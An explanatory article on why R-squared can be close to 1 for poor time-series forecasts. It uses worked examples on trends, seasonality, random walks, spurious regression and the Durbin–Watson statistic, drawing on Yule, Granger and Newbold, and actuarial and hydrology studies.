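# R-squared in time-series forecasting: why values near 1 can go with poor forecasts

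## What R-squared measures and what a forecast needs

R-squared (R²), or the coefficient of determination, measures how closely a model's values match a set of observations. It compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average of the observations every time. A score of 1 means that the model makes no errors, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the average. Regression software usually reports R² by default, and people who build forecasting models often cite it as evidence that a model works. This evidence can be weak when the data are in time order, because a model can score above 0.95 and still forecast no better than repeating the last value. Explaining why requires some terms from time-series analysis and an exact definition of R², since several are in use.

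### Series, fits and forecasts

A time series is a set of observations recorded in order, such as a daily share price or a monthly unemployment rate. Linton's *Time Series for Economics and Finance* treats trend and seasonality as the key features of a time series. A trend is a persistent movement up or down. The S&P 500 index of American share prices has a strong upward trend, interrupted by several long reversals. Seasonality is regular variation of known period that follows the calendar. One of Linton's examples is the monthly average of daily maximum temperatures at Oxford since 1850. Temperatures vary so much between summer and winter that a reader of the plot can hardly tell whether the climate has warmed.

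Neighbouring values in a time series often resemble each other, even without a trend or a season. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. The textbook chapter *Time series components* recommends plotting each observation against the one before it. If the points tend to rise from left to right, the autocorrelation is positive, and if they show no pattern, there is none. White noise is a series with no pattern, only random scatter about a level.

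A random walk behaves very differently. Each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + e_t$$

The shocks $e_t$ are white noise, but the series is not, because each shock permanently changes its level. A random walk can move far from its starting value and has no fixed average that it tends to return to.

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that its values lie close to existing data. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of squared errors. Forecasting means stating a value before anyone has observed it, and the forecast horizon is the number of periods ahead that value lies. Forecasting a share price one day ahead is a different task from forecasting it one year ahead, so an accuracy figure means little without a horizon.

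In-sample results come from the data used to fit the model, and out-of-sample results come from later data not used to fit it. A model can produce a value for every past observation, but *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of University of New Mexico course slides, points out that these fitted values are often not true forecasts, because the parameters are estimated from all the data. For example, if the model is the average of a year's monthly figures, its fitted value for March already includes the figures for April to December. To get an out-of-sample result, forecasters leave some observations, called held-out data, out of the fitting.

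In *Forecasting Megaelectron-Volt Electron Flux in the Earth's Outer Radiation Belt*, Kieokaew, Ginisty and colleagues (2026) forecast the flux of high-energy electrons, which can damage satellites, six hours ahead at 33 positions in the radiation belt. They trained their models on data from 2013 to 2023 and held out January to June 2024 for testing. Their best model had an average R² of 0.9 on the held-out months, compared with less than 0.78 for every other model they tried.

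### One minus SSE over SST

Write $y_i$ for the observations, $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's values and $\bar{y}$ for the mean of the observations. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SSE}{SST}, \qquad SSE = \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad SST = \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2$$

SSE is the model's sum of squared errors. SST is the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their mean, which is also the sum of squared errors from predicting that mean for every observation.

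Suppose sales in six successive months are 15, 37, 52, 59, 83 and 92. These numbers come from Tarald Kvålseth's 1985 paper *Cautionary Note about R²*. Kobayashi (2026) reproduces them in *Calculate and Compare Multiple Definitions of Coefficient of Determination*, the manual of a software package built around Kvålseth's paper. Their mean is 56.3, and the least-squares line through them has an intercept of 3.33 and a slope of 15.14 a month.

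| Month | Observed | Line | Error of line | Squared | Error of mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18.5 | −3.5 | 12.1 | −41.3 | 1,708.4 |
| 2 | 37 | 33.6 | 3.4 | 11.4 | −19.3 | 373.8 |
| 3 | 52 | 48.8 | 3.2 | 10.5 | −4.3 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 59 | 63.9 | −4.9 | 24.1 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 83 | 79.0 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 711.1 |
| 6 | 92 | 94.2 | −2.2 | 4.8 | 35.7 | 1,272.1 |
| Sum | | | | 78.5 | | 4,091.3 |

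So R² = 1 − 78.5/4,091.3 = 0.981. The line's squared errors add up to about 2% of the mean's, and R² is the other 98%. Likewise, an R² of 0.9 for the electron forecasts means that their squared errors added up to a tenth of what predicting the mean every time would have produced.

R² cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, because a model's errors can be arbitrarily large. Textbooks often describe it as a proportion, which wrongly suggests that it cannot fall below 0. *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026), which estimates the quality of video calls, uses the formula above and notes that a negative value means the model predicts worse than the mean does. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) reports negative values for one part of its analysis.

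R-squared is also undefined when all the observations are equal, because SST is then zero. In that case, scikit-learn's `r2_score` returns 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 otherwise.

### Three formulas under one name

Kvålseth found eight formulas for R² in use and added a ninth. Three of them matter for forecasting:

- one minus SSE over SST, as above;
- explained variance over total variance, $\sum(\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})^2 / \sum(y_i - \bar{y})^2$;
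- the squared correlation between the model's values and the observations.

For the line through the six sales figures, each of these formulas gives 0.981. That agreement is a consequence of how least squares works. Split each deviation from the mean into a part that the line accounts for and an error, then square and add up:

$$\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2 = \sum (\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})^2 + \sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + 2\sum (\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

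When a least-squares model has an intercept (a constant term estimated from the data), its errors on the fitting data sum to zero and are uncorrelated with its fitted values. The last sum is therefore zero, which leaves total variation equal to explained variation plus SSE. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) derives R-squared from this identity. Dividing the identity by total variation shows that the first two formulas must agree.

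Because the errors are uncorrelated with the fitted values, the covariance between observations and fitted values equals the variance of the fitted values. The squared correlation between observations and fitted values is therefore explained variance divided by total variance, which is R². With a single predictor, R² also equals the squared correlation between predictor and outcome, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows. R² cannot be negative in this setting, because least squares could have chosen a flat line at the mean, which has an R² of 0.

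The three formulas no longer agree when the model has no intercept. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the tutorial for the kvr2 package, generates ten points scattered around the line 50 + 2x. A least-squares line with an intercept scores 0.90 on all three formulas. A line forced through the origin fits the points poorly, and the formulas then give −17.2 for one minus SSE over SST, 26.2 for explained over total variance and 0.90 for the squared correlation. The standard summary in the statistical language R makes this poor fit look good. It reports 0.85 because, for a model without an intercept, it compares the errors with those of predicting zero.

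Forecasters apply a model to data on which they did not fit it, and there the errors need not sum to zero or be uncorrelated with the forecasts. Suppose monthly demand has no trend and is 96, 104, 100, 108, 92 and 100 units. The mean is 100 and SST is 160. If each forecast is exactly 20 units too high, the forecasts are 116, 124, 120, 128, 112 and 120. They rise and fall by the same amounts as demand, so the squared correlation is 1, but a business that ordered stock to match them would have too much every month. Every error is 20, so SSE is 6 × 400 = 2,400 and R² is 1 − 2,400/160 = −14.

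A constant offset is only one way to go wrong. The table sets it beside two other bad forecasts of the same series.

| Forecast | One minus SSE over SST | Explained over total variance | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 too high | −14 | 16 | 1 |
| Right direction, swings twice too large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Mirror image: up when the series goes down | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The mirror-image forecast gets the direction of every movement wrong, and its squared correlation is still perfect, because squaring removes the minus sign.

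A piece of algebra ties these cases together. Let $r$ be the correlation between forecast and outcome, $s_f$ and $s_y$ their standard deviations, and $\bar{f}$ and $\bar{y}$ their means. Then

$$1 - \frac{SSE}{SST} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{f} - \bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2$$

The first subtracted term penalizes swings of the wrong size or direction, and the second penalizes bias, meaning a forecast that is too high or too low on average. Neither term can be negative, so one minus SSE over SST cannot exceed the squared correlation. For the forecast that is 20 too high, the swings are right and the bias term is 400/26.7 = 15, which gives 1 − 15 = −14. Both terms are zero for a least-squares fit with an intercept when it is evaluated on the data used to fit it.

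In weather forecasting, Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, used decompositions of squared-error measures to identify which aspects of a forecast the correlation and its square leave out. The guide *Forecast verification*, which draws on Murphy's work, lists bias, association and accuracy as separate qualities, and correlation measures only association.

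The squared correlation is still useful. It equals the R² that the forecast would reach after the best possible linear correction, which here means subtracting the bias of 20. But the correction has to be estimated from earlier data, and the bias may be a different size next year.

"Explained variance" also has more than one meaning. Some authors measure the variation of the forecasts around their own mean instead of the mean of the observations, which changes the 16 in the table to 1. Scikit-learn has a separate explained-variance score, which equals R² when the errors average zero. It uses the variance of the errors, so a constant offset doesn't affect it. The forecast that is 20 too high would therefore score 1 on this measure too. Anyone who sees a high R² in a forecasting paper should check which formula produced it.

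Kvålseth, according to kvr2, generally preferred 1 − SSE/SST because it never exceeds 1 and can be clearly interpreted as a reduction in error. The case for it is even stronger for forecasts, since it is the only one of the three that responds to bias in the right direction. R² therefore means 1 − SSE/SST from here on, and the squared correlation is always called the squared correlation.

### A ratio without units

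SSE and SST are both in squared units of the data, so the units cancel in R². It is 0.981 whether the sales are recorded in single items or in thousands. This is convenient for comparing models on the same data, but R² alone doesn't give the size of the errors. The sales line's typical error is about 4 units, a figure that has to come from another measure, such as the root mean squared error. Whether 4 is small depends on the consequences of a wrong forecast.

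Models with the same errors can have very different values of R². In the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, Clay Ford simulated 100 points around a straight line, with the predictor running from 1 to 10. R² was 0.94 and the mean squared error was 0.647. When Ford narrowed the predictor's range to between 1 and 2 and kept the same line and random noise, the mean squared error stayed at 0.647 but R² dropped to 0.15. The narrower range made the outcomes less spread out, so SST was smaller and the mean was a much better guess.

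The forecast that is always 20 too high shows the same thing. Its R² was −14 on the flat series. On the rising sales series, the same constant error again gives an SSE of 2,400, but SST is now 4,091, so R² is 0.41. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the first forecast useless and the second moderately good, though both are 20 units too high every month.

### The mean as a forecast

R² always compares a model with the mean, even when the mean is a poor forecast of the series. On held-out data, the forecaster must also choose which mean to use. Forecasters have other baselines, which are simple forecasts to compare a model against, and two of them are no harder to compute than the mean.

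The persistence forecast sets every future value equal to the last one observed. If sales are 92 in month 6, the forecast made that month is 92 for month 7 and all later months.

The seasonal naive forecast is the value from the same point in the previous cycle. In a series with a yearly pattern, the forecast for next January is last January's value, and in one with a weekly pattern, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's.

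The best simple forecast depends on the kind of series. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, the historical mean is the best possible forecast for white noise, persistence is best for a random walk, and the seasonal naive forecast is best when each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus noise. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, places the mean and persistence at opposite ends of a range, because the mean weights all past values equally and persistence uses only the latest one.

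Persistence is also harder to beat than it looks. *Low-hanging fruit* cites Morlidge's 2014 study of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts were no better than persistence.

R² thus compares every forecast with the mean, at one end of Nau's range, whatever the series. This is a fair test if the data scatter around a fixed level, because no forecast can be expected to beat the true level. An R² of even 0.2 on held-out data would then mean that the model had found a predictable pattern. For the rising sales figures, however, the mean is a weak benchmark. Nearly three quarters of their SST comes from the first and last months, where the mean is off by 41 and 36 units and a straight line drawn by eye would have been closer.

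## How trend, season and slow movement push R-squared towards 1

Forecasting papers often treat an R² near 1 as evidence of accuracy. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025), which tests ways of retraining models when the data change, states that a value close to 1 "indicates high predictive power" and recommends R² for comparing models across datasets. But the series itself has a large influence on the score. Dividing SSE and SST by the number of observations gives

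$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the observations}}$$

A model whose typical error is a fifth of the standard deviation of the series has an R-squared of 0.96, and one whose typical error is a tenth of it has an R-squared of 0.99. R-squared rises when the errors shrink, but also when the observations spread out, as Ford's simulation showed. Trends, seasons and slow drift all spread the observations out, so they raise R-squared even if the errors stay the same size.

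### A steady trend

Consider a series that rises along a straight line, with random noise of standard deviation σ around it:

$$y_t = a + bt + e_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

Even a forecaster who knew a and b exactly would make errors of typical size σ, because nobody can predict the noise. The mean squared error is therefore about σ², however long the record is. The variance of the observations has a second component, which comes from the line. The whole numbers from 1 to n have a variance of (n² − 1)/12, and multiplying them by b multiplies that variance by b². So

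$$V = \frac{b^2(n^2-1)}{12}, \qquad R^2 \approx \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

V grows with the square of n, so doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples V. The table shows the result for monthly data that rise by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units.

| Months of data | Variance from the trend | R² | Typical error, true line known | Typical error for next month, line estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
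| 12 | 11.9 | 0.32 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 47.9 | 0.66 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 299.9 | 0.92 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 120 | 1,199.9 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.1 |

The last column includes the error from having to estimate the line, which is larger when data are scarce. (The expected squared error for the next month is σ²[1 + (4n + 2)/(n(n − 1))].) Going from one year of data to ten reduces the typical forecast error only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.1, while R² triples.

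According to the course notes *Spurious regression*, R² can be artificially high when the outcome is trending, and adjusted R² has the same problem. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors, but it still compares the errors with the outcome's variation around its mean.

### The actuaries' argument

To set premiums, insurance actuaries need a trend factor, the rate at which the number or average cost of claims changes each year. They usually estimate it by fitting a line or curve to past claims, then decide how much credibility the estimate deserves, meaning how much weight to give it against other information. Van Slyke (1981), in *Credibility-Weighted Trend Factors*, concluded that a greater R² does not necessarily imply greater credibility for a trend.

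Barclay (1991), in *A Statistical Note on Trend Factors*, described R² as the statistic that actuaries still used most often to check a trend factor. They were satisfied if it was near 1, but if it was near 0 they considered the data almost useless and looked for a substitute. One large insurer had even used R² as the credibility of the trend.

In his counterexample, Barclay drew ten yearly figures at random from a normal distribution with mean 50 and variance 1, and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.037 and R² was 0.024. He then added 0 to the first figure, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on, and fitted the line again. The slope rose by exactly 1 and R² rose to 0.952, although every residual (the gap between an observation and the line) stayed the same.

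Fonticella (1998), in *The Usefulness of the R2 Statistic*, compared two fitted lines with the same SSE, 4.460. SST is 4.571 for the first and 93.121 for the second, so R² rises from about 0.02 to about 0.95. Fonticella thought the second line was unlikely to give better forecasts than the first. In the first case, an actuary can reasonably expect later values close to the mean, about 49.5. Replacing those data with something like a medical price index because of their low R² would discard a good forecast.

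R² can also be high when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Barclay generated ten yearly values from a square-root curve, which rises more and more slowly, and fitted exponential growth to them. The fit had an R² of 0.946 and implied growth of 9.3% a year. Two years past the end of the data, the exponential curve was at 107.0 and the true curve was at 90.1, an error of 18.7%. A forecast that repeated the last observed value, 82.9, would have been only 8% too low. The wrong shape was visible in the residuals, which were negative at first, then positive for several years, then negative again. Residuals from a suitable curve change sign more irregularly.

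Fonticella thought R² was still useful as a measure of how clearly the slope differs from zero. For a straight line fitted to n observations, the usual test statistic for the slope satisfies

$$t^2 = (n-2)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

so at a fixed n a higher R² does mean stronger evidence of a slope. Barclay's two lines have t-values of about 0.4 and 12.6, and only the second series has a trend. But the test assumes that the errors are independent from one period to the next, and in many time series they are not.

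### A regular season

A seasonal pattern has a similar effect, except that the extra variance stops growing once the record covers whole cycles. A sine wave that swings A units above and below its centre has a variance of A²/2 over a full cycle. With noise of variance σ² around it, a model that reproduces the wave scores

$$R^2 \approx \frac{A^2/2}{A^2/2 + \sigma^2}$$

If temperatures follow a sine wave that swings 10 degrees either side of their annual average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a model that predicts the seasonal cycle exactly has an R² of 50/54, or 0.93. Its only input is the date. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's value for the same month, needs no model. Its errors contain the noise from both years, so its mean squared error is twice the noise variance, or 8, and its R² is 1 − 8/54 = 0.85. Neither forecast helps predict whether next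 July will be warmer than a normal July.

Hydrologists judge simulations of river flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R-squared (1 − SSE/SST) under another name. In *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026) predicted daily flow at 20,338 gauges from the date alone, using each gauge's average flow on that calendar day in all the other years. The median score was 0.11, because most rivers depend heavily on irregular weather. But the score was above 0.5 at 10% of the gauges, and above 0.8 at a few. The high scores came mostly from cold regions, where snow builds up and melts every year, and from the monsoon tropics.

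Ruzzante and colleagues also split the variance of each river's flow into a seasonal part, a year-to-year part and an irregular part. The overall score is the average of the scores on the parts, weighted by each part's share of the variance. In the Candeias River in Brazil, the seasonal part accounts for 86% of the variance. A model that reproduced the river's average year perfectly but scored 0 on the other two parts would have an overall R² of 0.86.

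Ruzzante and colleagues found a similar pattern in 18 working hydrologic models. All 18 had higher overall scores on rivers where the seasonal part made up more than half of the variance. Yet 16 of them were worse on those same rivers at simulating the year-to-year part, which matters most to anyone studying the effects of climate change. The weighting explains why a poor year-to-year simulation lowers the overall score only slightly, but not why the simulation is poor. Ruzzante and colleagues suspect that models trained on many rivers at once learn the easy seasonal pattern at the expense of the rest. But six of the models were fitted to each river separately, so the researchers also suggest missing processes, such as glacier change, and sparse weather data as possible causes.

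Hydrologists are still debating what to do about such scores. Williams (2025) argued that the scores confound a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. In *Comment on Williams (2025)*, Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) accept that these concerns are valid.

### Slow movement without a trend

Many series, such as the water level of a large lake, have neither a trend nor a season but still change little from one observation to the next. We assume that such a series is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. Its variance is γ, and its lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before, is ρ.

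The error of the persistence forecast is the change from one value to the next. The variance of that change is γ + γ − 2ργ, or 2γ(1 − ρ). Dividing by γ and subtracting from 1 gives

$$R^2_{\text{persistence}} = 1 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1$$

With ρ = 0.99, repeating the last value scores 0.98.

How much better a good model could do depends on the process that generates the data. The standard simple case is a first-order autoregression, in which each value's distance from the mean is ρ times the previous distance plus a new shock. The best forecast is slightly closer to the mean than the last value, and its R² is ρ².

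| Lag-one autocorrelation | R² of persistence | R² of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9801 |

The gap between the two columns is (1 − ρ)², which shrinks quickly as ρ approaches 1. In the last row, knowing the process perfectly raises R² only in the fourth decimal place compared with repeating the last value, and reduces squared errors by half a per cent. So an elaborate model of such a series with an R² of 0.98 may only be repeating the last value.

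Granger and Newbold (1974) observed that a naive "no change" model, which repeats the last value as the forecast, often gives adequate, though not optimal, forecasts of economic series, because many of them behave like random walks or nearly so.

R-squared also depends heavily on the horizon. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, a persistence forecast h periods ahead has an R-squared of 2ρ^h − 1. With daily data and ρ = 0.99, R-squared falls from 0.98 one day ahead to 0.48 at 30 days and to about 0 at 69 days.

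### Random walks

A random walk has no fixed variance, so the formula with ρ doesn't apply. Its SST depends on how much of the walk the forecaster has observed.

Let s² be the variance of each shock. Two values that are k periods apart differ by the sum of k shocks, so their expected squared difference is ks². The variance of any n numbers equals half the average squared difference over all pairs, counting each number's pairing with itself. For positions 1 to n the average gap in such pairs is (n² − 1)/(3n). The expected variance within a window of n observations is therefore

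$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n^2-1}{3n}\,s^2 = \frac{s^2(n^2-1)}{6n}$$

The persistence forecast misses each value by one shock, which gives it a mean squared error of s². Dividing this by the expected variance gives

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{6n}{n^2-1} \approx 1 - \frac{6}{n}$$

Persistence therefore has an R-squared of about 0.94 over 100 periods and 0.994 over 1,000, although the shocks are equally unpredictable in both windows.

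This formula is a ratio of two expectations, so it differs from the average R² over many random walks. Walks that stay near their starting level have a small SST and pull the average down. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but the R² in any one window can be well above or below it.

Fitting a straight line to a random walk also produces a misleading R². Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks without drift, which have no trend because their upward and downward steps balance out on average. Regressing such a series on time still gives an R² of around 0.44, whatever the sample size n. A long random walk looks like a short one drawn on a larger scale, so its variation around the mean and its variation around the fitted line both grow in proportion to n. The ratio between them, which determines R², therefore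 stays about the same.

For a long random walk, the expected variance is s²n/6 around the mean and s²n/15 around the fitted line. One minus the ratio of these expectations would suggest an R² of 0.6, which is only a rough approximation to Nelson and Kang's figure.

In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) simulated an economy in which consumption follows a random walk without drift, and regressed 150 quarters of it on time. R² was 0.66 in their printed example, and the median over 1,000 simulations was 0.42. A conventional test that should find a false trend 10% of the time found one 91% of the time. Fonticella's reading of R² as evidence of a slope fails here because the residuals around the line are strongly autocorrelated.

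Extending such a trend gives worse forecasts than persistence. If a forecaster fits the line to n periods of a long random walk and extends it one period ahead, the expected squared error is about (2n/15 + 1)s². With 150 periods that is 21s², compared with s² for persistence, so the typical error is about 4.6 times as large.

If the walk drifts, R² rises towards 1 as the sample size n grows, because the drift adds variance in proportion to n² and the random steps add it only in proportion to n. With a drift of 0.1s per period and 1,000 periods, the ratio of expectations for a line fitted on time is about 0.93. Although the drift is real, the line is still a bad guide to the next value, because the walk does not tend to return to it.

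### Longer windows and finer sampling

The choice of evaluation period can therefore change R² while the model and its errors stay the same. This happens with the flat demand series from earlier (96, 104, 100, 108, 92 and 100 units, with an SST of 160) if demand jumps by 50 units after those six months and repeats the same pattern for another six. A forecast of 100 for every month of the first half and 150 for every month of the second has an R² of 0 in each half. Over the full year, SSE is 320, but SST is 7,820 because the mean of each half lies 25 units from the overall mean of 125, so R² is 0.96.

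Joining two periods adds their SSEs together. It also adds their SSTs, plus an amount that depends on the distance between their means. The combined R² therefore can't be lower than the worse of the two periods' scores, but it can be higher than both. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with river flows in *The divide and measure nonconformity*. In one example, a model scores 0.77 on an ordinary period, 0.75 on a period with a large peak in the flow, and 0.80 on the two together.

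This makes scores from different periods hard to compare, even for the same model. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) also note in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* that, in river data, a few time steps can account for much of a model's total error. Including or excluding those steps may change how the model is judged.

Sampling more often raises R² in a different way. The table shows the R² that the random-walk formula gives for a persistence forecast over one year of the same random walk, recorded at three frequencies.

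| Observations in the year | Each forecast looks ahead | R² of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | one month | 0.50 |
| 52 | one week | 0.88 |
| 250 | one trading day | 0.98 |

The errors are smaller in the last row because the series has less time to move in a day than in a month. But SST per observation still reflects how far the series moved over the whole year. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the series, and a month-ahead forecast is no more accurate than it was with monthly data.

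The same thing happens with slow-moving stationary series. If a first-order autoregression has ρ = 0.99 from day to day, the autocorrelation between values a week apart is 0.99⁷, or 0.93, and persistence has an R² of 0.86 on weekly data and 0.999 on hourly data. A company that orders stock a month in advance should therefore ignore an R² for forecasts one hour ahead, however high it is.

### When the high value is earned

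A high R² on trending data can go with good forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of the series that rises by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units, and wants to forecast month 132. If the trend continues, the fitted line will be much more accurate than the last value or the past mean, because it extends the trend. The line will typically be off by about 5 units. The last value will typically be off by about 14, because the series rises by 12 units in the meantime, and the past mean will be about 71 units too low.

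Extending a fitted trend gives a good forecast only if the trend continues, which a fit to past data cannot guarantee. Stock and Watson extended two straight-line trends in the logarithm of US output per person, one fitted to the 1950s and the other to the 1960s. The two lines gave very different forecasts for 1987, and neither was close to actual output per person. If growth had been stable, the forecasts would have been similar.

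Even when the trend continues, the high R² comes from the trend, so any variable added to the model has to be judged separately. If the forecaster adds advertising spending to the 120-month model and it is useless, R² stays at 0.980. If it removes a fifth of the remaining squared error, which would be a valuable improvement, R² rises only to 0.984. On a series with the same noise and no trend, the same variable would raise R² from 0 to 0.20. If the forecaster leaves out the trend line and uses advertising alone, R² may be high merely because advertising has also been rising.

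## Why unrelated series can appear to explain each other

A spurious regression shows a strong relation between unrelated series, such as rising sales and useless advertising. The classic example comes from Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), which compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the standardized death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period and their correlation was 0.95, so a straight line that predicts one from the other has an R² of 0.90.

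Yule imagined an enthusiast who credited both declines to the progress of science, but Yule himself considered the correlation meaningless. Yet it easily passed the usual significance test. For 46 independent observations of two unrelated variables, the correlation has a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.147. Yule's correlation was 6.45 times as large, which put the odds against its arising by chance at many millions to one.

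The calculated standard error was far too small because the years were not independent. The marriage share fell for years at a time. The death rate was below its average in only one of the first 23 years and above it in only five of the last 23. The 46 years therefore held much less information than 46 independent observations would have.

### Two series with steady trends

The simplest way to get a spurious regression is to take two series that each follow a straight line:

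$$y_t = a + bt + e_t, \qquad x_t = c + dt + u_t$$

The noise terms e and u are independent of each other and from one period to the next, so the series have nothing in common except time. Their covariance comes entirely from the two lines and equals bd(n² − 1)/12. Squaring it and dividing by the variances of the two series gives

$$R^2_{y \text{ on } x} \approx R^2_{y \text{ on time}} \times R^2_{x \text{ on time}}$$

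The table applies this to two unrelated series that each rise by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units.

| Months of data | R² of each series on time | R² of one series on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 120 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If one series rises and the other falls, the slope is negative but R² is the same. Real examples are easy to find. In one from an Economics Committee Newsletter, the number of honey-producing bee colonies in the United States and the marriage rate in Vermont have a correlation of 0.94, and hence an R² of 0.88.

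A forecaster who predicts y from x in this way is in effect using x as a proxy for the date. The forecasts are good while both trends continue. If x levels off for reasons unrelated to y, the forecast for y levels off too, even though y keeps rising.

### Random walks with no trend

Two series can also be strongly correlated when neither has a trend. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, whose correlation over a full cycle is zero. If the cycle lasts for centuries and the record covers a few decades, each wave is nearly a straight line within the record. The correlation is then usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where in the cycle the record falls, and is least often near its true value of zero.

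A random walk behaves similarly, but less strictly. Yule calculated that if the first of ten consecutive values is 1 unit above their average, the later values are expected to decline steadily, with the last 0.58 units below the average. In white noise, the other nine values are each expected to be 0.11 units below the average, with no slope. So a stretch of a random walk tends to slope up or down, and two sloping stretches are correlated.

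Nelson and Kang found an R² of about 0.44 for random walks regressed on time. Linear trends alone would therefore give two independent walks an average R² of roughly 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19, when one is regressed on the other. Chance similarities in their movements around those trends add a little more.

Yule checked the argument by hand. He made series of independent numbers by drawing playing cards, and later numbered counters from a bag, and took running totals to make random walks. He also built smoother series in which the changes were autocorrelated, so that a rise usually followed a rise. For each kind of series, he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten values. The table converts his results to R².

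| Kind of series | Average R² | Share of pairs with R² above 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 0.26 | 3% |
| Smoother series | 0.62 | 37% |

Yule concluded that only series smoother than random walks tend to produce nonsense correlations. He thought random walks made correlations much less reliable but did not "tend definitely to mislead". Later researchers considered random walks a more serious problem, mainly because they make significance tests unreliable.

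### Granger and Newbold's simulations

In the early 1970s economists were still publishing regressions with a very high R² and strongly autocorrelated errors. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, mentioned one with an R² of 0.997. To test how far such results could be trusted, they generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other.

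The usual test divides the estimated slope by its standard error. If the series are unrelated, this ratio should average about 0.8 in absolute size and exceed 2 about 5% of the time. In the simulations it averaged 4.5, and the test wrongly indicated a relation in about three-quarters of the pairs. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for significance should have been 11.2, not 2.

Granger and Newbold then regressed a random walk on up to five others, again with 100 simulations in each case. The table gives adjusted R², which they call corrected R².

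| Unrelated predictors | No-relation hypothesis wrongly rejected | Average corrected R², levels | Average corrected R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.012 |

The last column shows the effect of differencing, or replacing each series with its period-to-period changes. The changes of a random walk are white noise, so they have no tilts or bends to match. After differencing, the test wrongly rejected the hypothesis in only 2% to 10% of the simulations, about right for a 5% test. Granger and Newbold got similar results when they added independent noise to the walks. Corrected R² then ranged from 0.20 with one predictor to 0.45 with five before differencing, and was again close to zero after it.

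R² rises with the number of random walks used as predictors because least squares can combine their wandering curves to fit the outcome more closely. Adjusted R² doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the increase that independent observations would produce. Phillips (1998), in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*, later explained the pattern by extending Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous curve over an interval. In Phillips's version, random walks can also approximate such curves. Phillips argues on this basis in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that a regression between independent trending series can be a valid representation of them. This is reasonable as a description of the past, but if the predictors are independent of the outcome, there is no reason to expect the coefficients that fit one period to fit the next.

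Granger and Newbold also gave a real example. D. K. Sheppard had regressed British consumption on the money stock and on autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. Corrected R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. An R² of 0.99 in levels can therefore be very weak evidence of a relation. The result in changes does not prove that consumption and money are unrelated, since sixteen years provide too few changes to detect a modest relation. Granger and Newbold themselves called the example extreme.

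### The Durbin–Watson statistic

A spurious regression usually leaves traces in its errors. When two unrelated walks drift apart, the regression is too high for many periods in a row and then too low for many more. The Durbin–Watson statistic, d, measures this. With $\hat{e}_t$ for the error in period t and $r_1$ for the correlation between each error and the one before,

$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n} (\hat{e}_t - \hat{e}_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat{e}_t^2} \approx 2(1 - r_1)$$

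The Durbin-Watson statistic, d, is about 2 when a regression's errors are independent and close to 0 when each error nearly repeats the one before. Sheppard's regression in levels had a d of 0.59, so the correlation between successive errors was about 0.7. The regression in changes had a d of 2.21.

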